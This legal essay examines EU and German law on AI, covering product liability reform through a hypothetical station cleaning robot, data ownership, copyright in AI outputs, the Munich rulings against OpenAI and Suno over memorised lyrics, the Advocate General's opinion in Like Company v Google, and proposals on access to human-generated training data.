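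A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A producer that keeps control of a product after it comes onto the market, for instance through updates, is now also liable for defects that arise during that period. This removes part of the difficulty Zech described in 2020, that the victim of a learning robot had to prove what had been wrong with it at the start.

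Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the rules make this easier. If a victim's claim is plausible, the court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the producer doesn't, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. When proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions.

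The defence for development risks remains. A producer escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the producer's own engineers knew is irrelevant. Member states may exclude this defence for certain kinds of product, but only under strict conditions.

The reform also removes upper limits on liability, as the German chamber organisation DIHK explains in *Product liability extended*. The 1989 act had limited payments for personal injury to €85 million per product or defect. Zech had wanted strict liability with upper limits, but the new law has neither.

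### A cleaning robot in a railway station

Suppose a company that runs a station buys a new cleaning robot in March 2027. The robot keeps learning after it is put to work, and during its night shifts it learns that low obstacles are usually suitcases, which roll away when pushed. One morning it pushes a woman who is kneeling to tie her shoe, and she breaks her wrist.

A woman knocked over by a cleaning robot in a station can sue the producer without showing that anyone was careless. Knocking someone over during ordinary cleaning may well count as an obvious malfunction. If the court disagrees, it can order the producer to hand over the robot's logs and training records. If even experts cannot explain why the robot pushed her, she can still win by showing that a defect is likely. The producer cannot excuse itself just by saying that the robot learned the behaviour in the station, because the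 producer designed it to keep learning.

The development risk defence would probably fail too, because a simple test with a kneeling person might have revealed the problem. Her case would have been much harder under the old law, since the producer could have argued that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

Now suppose that no known test could have revealed the behaviour, which appeared only after months of learning and which no researcher had ever described. The station company had also monitored the robot carefully. Who pays the woman then depends on the rule:

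| Rule | Producer | Station company |
|---|---|---|
| Zech's opinion | Pays | Does not pay, because running digital systems is not its main business |
| Juristentag resolutions | Pays, if lawmakers include cleaning robots | Pays only if the robot is about as dangerous as a car and lawmakers include it |
| Parliament's draft with Voss's list | Does not pay | Pays |
| Parliament's draft as adopted | Does not pay | Does not pay |
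| Law from 9 December 2026 | Does not pay | Does not pay |

Such cases will probably be rare. It is hard to prove that nobody in the world could have discovered a defect, and courts may become sceptical of producers who call a learning system's failure unforeseeable, since such systems are known to fail in unexpected ways. For most people injured by a robot, the new rules should therefore come close to strict producer liability. They do less to achieve Zech's other aim, to make producers consider whether a robot is worth the harm it causes even when it has no defect.

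The station company's position has hardly changed. If the woman cannot get compensation from the producer, perhaps because it is insolvent, she has to prove that the company was negligent. The AI Liability Directive might have helped her prove the causal link, but the company's careful monitoring would still have defeated her claim. Germany could still make operators strictly liable, because the Product Liability Directive does not affect national claims based on something other than a defect. The working group wanted to wait until a sufficiently dangerous system was ready for the market, and to decide only then whether consumers should be liable too.

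## Who may own or use data, training material and AI output

Zech treats intellectual property as the counterpart of liability. Strict liability makes innovators bear the harm, while exclusive rights let them collect some of the benefits that others would otherwise get for free. In 2023 he wrote that lawmakers have to see risks and benefits "in parallel", but that the state should intervene only where necessary, which for benefits means only where the market fails. He saw no such failure in AI, present or imminent, and therefore no need for new intellectual property rights "for the time being".

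The parallel is limited because an exclusive right restricts everyone else, whereas liability changes what a firm pays and leaves others free to act. Any number of people could use the same information at once without depleting it, so restricting its use has a drawback even when the right achieves its purpose. This is a good reason to ask for evidence of market failure before creating such a right.

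### One reading from a harvester

In his 2012 habilitation, *Information als Schutzgegenstand*, Zech distinguished three levels of information. When a sensor in a combine harvester records that the grain at one spot in a field was 14% moist at 10 a.m., the semantic level is the meaning of that record. The syntactic level is the string of signs that encodes it, and the structural level is the physical carrier, such as a memory chip.

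Someone can take the carrier, the signs or the meaning without taking all three. A thief who steals the chip takes the carrier, which ordinary property law covers. Someone who copies the file takes the signs, but the farmer still has both chip and file. A neighbour who tests grain from the same spot with his own device learns the same fact without touching the file. An exclusive right over the meaning would stop him from using that fact, whereas a right over the signs would only stop people from copying the file.

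*Data as a Tradeable Commodity* (2016), a book chapter from Zech's Basel years, discusses a right of the narrower kind. It would belong to the data producer, meaning whoever is economically responsible for recording the data. That would probably be the farmer, or a contractor who harvests for her, not the manufacturer. The right's main attraction was that it would make data easier to trade. A firm that hands over its data can lose control of them, so it may prefer to keep them to itself. A right enforceable against everyone would make selling them safer. In January 2017 the European Commission put a data producer's right for machine data up for discussion.

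Many economists and lawyers opposed the proposed right over data. Wolfgang Kerber, an economist in Marburg, argued in 2016 that firms already had enough reason to produce data. A farmer, for example, uses a harvester that measures moisture because she wants dry grain, and she needs no further reward. Whoever runs the server can also keep others from using the data without any legal right over it. A right over recorded data, rather than the facts it describes, can also be broader than it looks. Once the grain has gone to the mill, nobody can measure it again, so a right over the only record is in practice a right over the fact. A developer who wanted to train a model on readings from 50,000 harvesters would also have to find out who was economically responsible for each of them.

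By Zech's own test, then, the case for the right is weak, and the EU never created it.

The EU Data Act of 2023, which has applied since September 2025, gives users access to data instead of ownership. The farmer can demand the readings from the manufacturer and have them sent to an independent repair shop. The manufacturer may use non-personal readings only under a contract with her. She may not use the readings to develop a rival harvester, and the manufacturer can insist on safeguards for trade secrets. The act also denies manufacturers the EU's special database right over data from connected products, which might otherwise have had the same effect as a data producer's right.

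This suits the problem, which was that manufacturers were withholding data, not that there was too little of it. But the contract requirement is weaker than it seems, because a manufacturer can put the farmer's consent in the terms of sale, and a farmer who needs a harvester by July is unlikely to refuse to sign.

Zech and Andreas Sattler edited *The EU Data Act: First Assessments*, a volume from a workshop that the Weizenbaum Institute held in June 2023 with Humboldt University and the research centre CIPLITEC. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Aktuelles*, the contributions show open questions and conflicts with other areas of law, which the EU's Court of Justice will largely have to resolve. For example, the harvester's readings also show where its driver was at 10 a.m., so the farmer may need a legal basis under data protection law before she can have them.

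### A picture, an invention and a model

Zech's 2023 conclusion also covers what AI systems produce, for which he had still considered something like a related right in 2020.

If a designer types one sentence into an image generator and gets a poster of a lighthouse, she probably has no copyright in it, and a competitor may copy it. EU copyright requires a human author's own creative choices, so her position improves if she directs the composition and reworks the picture herself. The copyright scholar Rosati concludes that AI-assisted content remains protectable if human involvement and control stay significant throughout. Zech's test gives no reason to create a new right for pictures without such involvement, because they cost next to nothing to make and people already make them in enormous numbers. A new right would also give firms an incentive to generate millions of pictures and then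 accuse illustrators of copying them.

An invention can be different. Suppose an AI system proposes a molecule that lowers blood pressure. Finding it was cheap, but clinical trials may cost hundreds of millions of euros, and without a patent a rival could sell the same drug as soon as the trials succeed. Zech has defended patents for this situation, where imitation is easy and the necessary investment is high. But the inventor's employer can already get a patent. In a 2024 case about an invention attributed to the AI system DABUS, the German Federal Court of Justice held that only a human can be an inventor, but that the applicant may name the person who caused the system to produce the invention.

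So Zech is right that no *new* right is necessary. But his test, which requires a market failure before lawmakers create a right, should also be applied to existing rights, a step he does not take in the 2023 comment. If an AI system can design a better bicycle bracket overnight and test it in simulation, a twenty-year patent may be a far larger reward than the investment justifies.

Trained models are the least certain case. Developers can keep a model's parameters secret, but a rival may not need them. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) describes how developers can extract worked reasoning from a large "teacher" model and use it to train a small "student". If rivals could use this method to match every expensive model within weeks, its developer might never recover the cost, and this would be a market failure in Zech's sense. Developers have nevertheless kept building larger models,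 so his conclusion holds for now, but it could change if copying made new models unprofitable to develop.

### Song lyrics inside a model

Training a model involves copying, because developers first have to download the works it learns from. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information such as patterns and correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, unless the rightholder has objected. For online works, the objection must be in machine-readable form. Both exceptions require lawful access to the works. In Zech's terms, the exceptions let people copy signs to extract what can be learned from them.

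A model sometimes retains the wording of its training texts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because its models had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' answers and found them too long and complex to match by chance. They concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that memorisation is reproduction. The exception for text and data mining covered the copies OpenAI made to prepare the training material, but not those that remained in the finished model. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the court also found infringement in the outputs, issued an injunction and ordered disclosure, but left the amount of damages to be decided later.

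Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that the exceptions permit training, provided the model does not memorise. That condition is hard to guarantee. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of 200 books various models had memorised. The results varied greatly by model and book, and in extreme cases the researchers could extract an entire book almost word for word.

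A critic in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court misunderstood machine learning and wrongly called memorisation reproduction. Nobody can find the lyrics in a file inside the model, but if a simple question reliably produces the whole text, how the model stores it matters little to the songwriter. The objection is stronger for a text that appears once in ten thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to draw the line at works that are easy to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy, though courts can at least test for it.

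The same Munich court faced this question on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA had entered identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song. The prompts contained the lyrics, the title and a style but no melody, and the court considered them simple. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Morrison Foerster expects this finding to be a focus of any appeal. As an independent basis for its judgment, the court found that Suno could not use the exception at all because it had circumvented YouTube's technical protection to obtain the recordings and therefore lacked lawful access. Neither Munich judgment is known to be final, and Förster (2026) noted in April that an appeal was pending in the OpenAI case.

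### The first generative AI case in Luxembourg

The Munich judges chose not to ask the Court of Justice to interpret the exception because they thought the law was clear enough. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they also noted that the court would clarify these questions in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian case in which a publisher accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions.

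Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers training on protected works generally lawful under the exception (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*). Developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EuGH-Gutachten*. But Szpunar wants the court to dismiss the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges follow him, they may leave undecided what the Munich court expected them to clarify. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) had urged the court to be cautious in *Comment of the European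 Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. The court has not yet ruled, and the opinion does not bind it.

Szpunar sees more risk for Google in how Gemini uses articles it retrieves while answering. Press publishers own only the way they express the news, so Gemini can report that a minister has resigned. But it may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses the article so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. It also matters whether Google got around a paywall. Google is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken effective measures against it.

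Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain, although no competition authority has found that they can. This objection also matters for Zech's test. A small publisher that depends on Google for readers may be unable to refuse Google's terms, even if its exclusive right is clear. The market then fails despite this right, and competition law would help more than another right.

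### When models learn from other models

Developers themselves may face a different shortage, a lack of human-generated data. "Legal Aspects of Access to Human-Generated Data ...", which Zech and seven co-authors wrote in 2024, also covers other things developers need for training, such as user feedback. A shorter version followed in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Zech wrote both with Lisa Markschies and researchers in Cambridge, Cologne and Düsseldorf.

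In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues worry that AI-generated text is filling the internet and that future models will learn from it. They compare the result to photocopying a photocopy. In their example, 99% of people wear blue hats and 1% wear red ones. The chance that a random sample of 20 people includes no red hats is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A model trained on such a sample describes only blue hats. If its output halves the share of red hats online to 0.5%, the chance of missing them in the next sample rises to about 90%, and eventually they disappear.

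The sample is tiny for illustration. With 1,000 people, the chance of missing every red hat is only about 1 in 23,000. In a real training set, the danger is therefore of missing things that are very rare relative to its size, such as a little-used dialect.

Companies that collected data before generative AI spread in 2022 have a lead that newcomers may not be able to close by spending money. Email and messaging providers also have large private collections of data. Feedback from millions of users helps established chatbots improve, which attracts more users.

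Existing law gives newcomers little help in obtaining data. Competition authorities can act against exclusive data contracts or attach access conditions to a merger. In most other cases, a newcomer has to show that a dominant company is abusing its position by refusing access without justification, which is difficult and slow. Germany created a special rule for data access in 2021, but it has had little visible effect. The group suspects that start-ups seeking venture capital do not base their business plans on a long lawsuit against a large technology company. The AI Act's rules on data quality bind developers but not the firms that supply them with data. Zech had already found the liability of those suppliers unclear.

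The group therefore suggests requiring holders of large clean datasets to share them with anyone who shows a need, at a price based on reasonable costs. Large AI platforms would have to let competitors offer models to the platforms' users, so that competitors could also collect feedback. A "data trustee" would store what remains of the pre-2022 data and add new material that is verifiably human. Developers might train on sensitive data through federated learning, in which the data stay where they are and only the model's updates leave. A global fund could collect fees and pass some on to the main contributors, as international agreements do for genetic resources.

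Authors may object that this protects old texts better than it supports the people who write new ones. The title of Strowel's *The risks of AI slop and AI model collapse* (2025) links the same danger to a different remedy, paying creators through a "dual right system". The group's fund could pay creators something, but its archive would still face a copyright problem, because Article 4 allows people to keep copies only as long as text and data mining requires and lets rightholders opt out. A trustee that stores protected works for future generations would probably need licences or a new exception.

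Privacy is a more serious problem, because much of the data that gives the big platforms their advantage is private emails and messages. The group acknowledges that someone could hack, leak or deliberately contaminate a central store, and that the trustee would have to remain trustworthy for decades. Federated learning avoids handing over the files, but this may not be enough, because the Munich cases show that a model can memorise songs in its training data, and it can memorise private letters in the same way.

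Researchers also dispute the technical premise. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight partly conflicting definitions of model collapse and argue that the popular account misreads the evidence. The effect depends largely on whether synthetic text replaces human text or is added to it. If ten of 1,000 human pages mention red hats and AI systems add 1,000 pages that don't, the share falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the ten pages are still there. Developers also choose to use synthetic data, as the teacher and student models show. Abbott and Marar (2026) argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that data are not currently a barrier to entry, because newcomers can buy training data or use openly available data.

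These objections weaken the case for compulsory sharing, which is also hard to reconcile with Zech's own rule that the state should wait until a market failure is at least imminent. The group instead appeals to precaution, because contamination becomes harder to undo with time. That argument supports the archive better than it supports compulsory sharing, since nobody can now collect the internet as it was in 2021. Limiting the archive to material that was already public would also avoid much of the privacy risk, but it would not reduce the platforms' advantage in private data.
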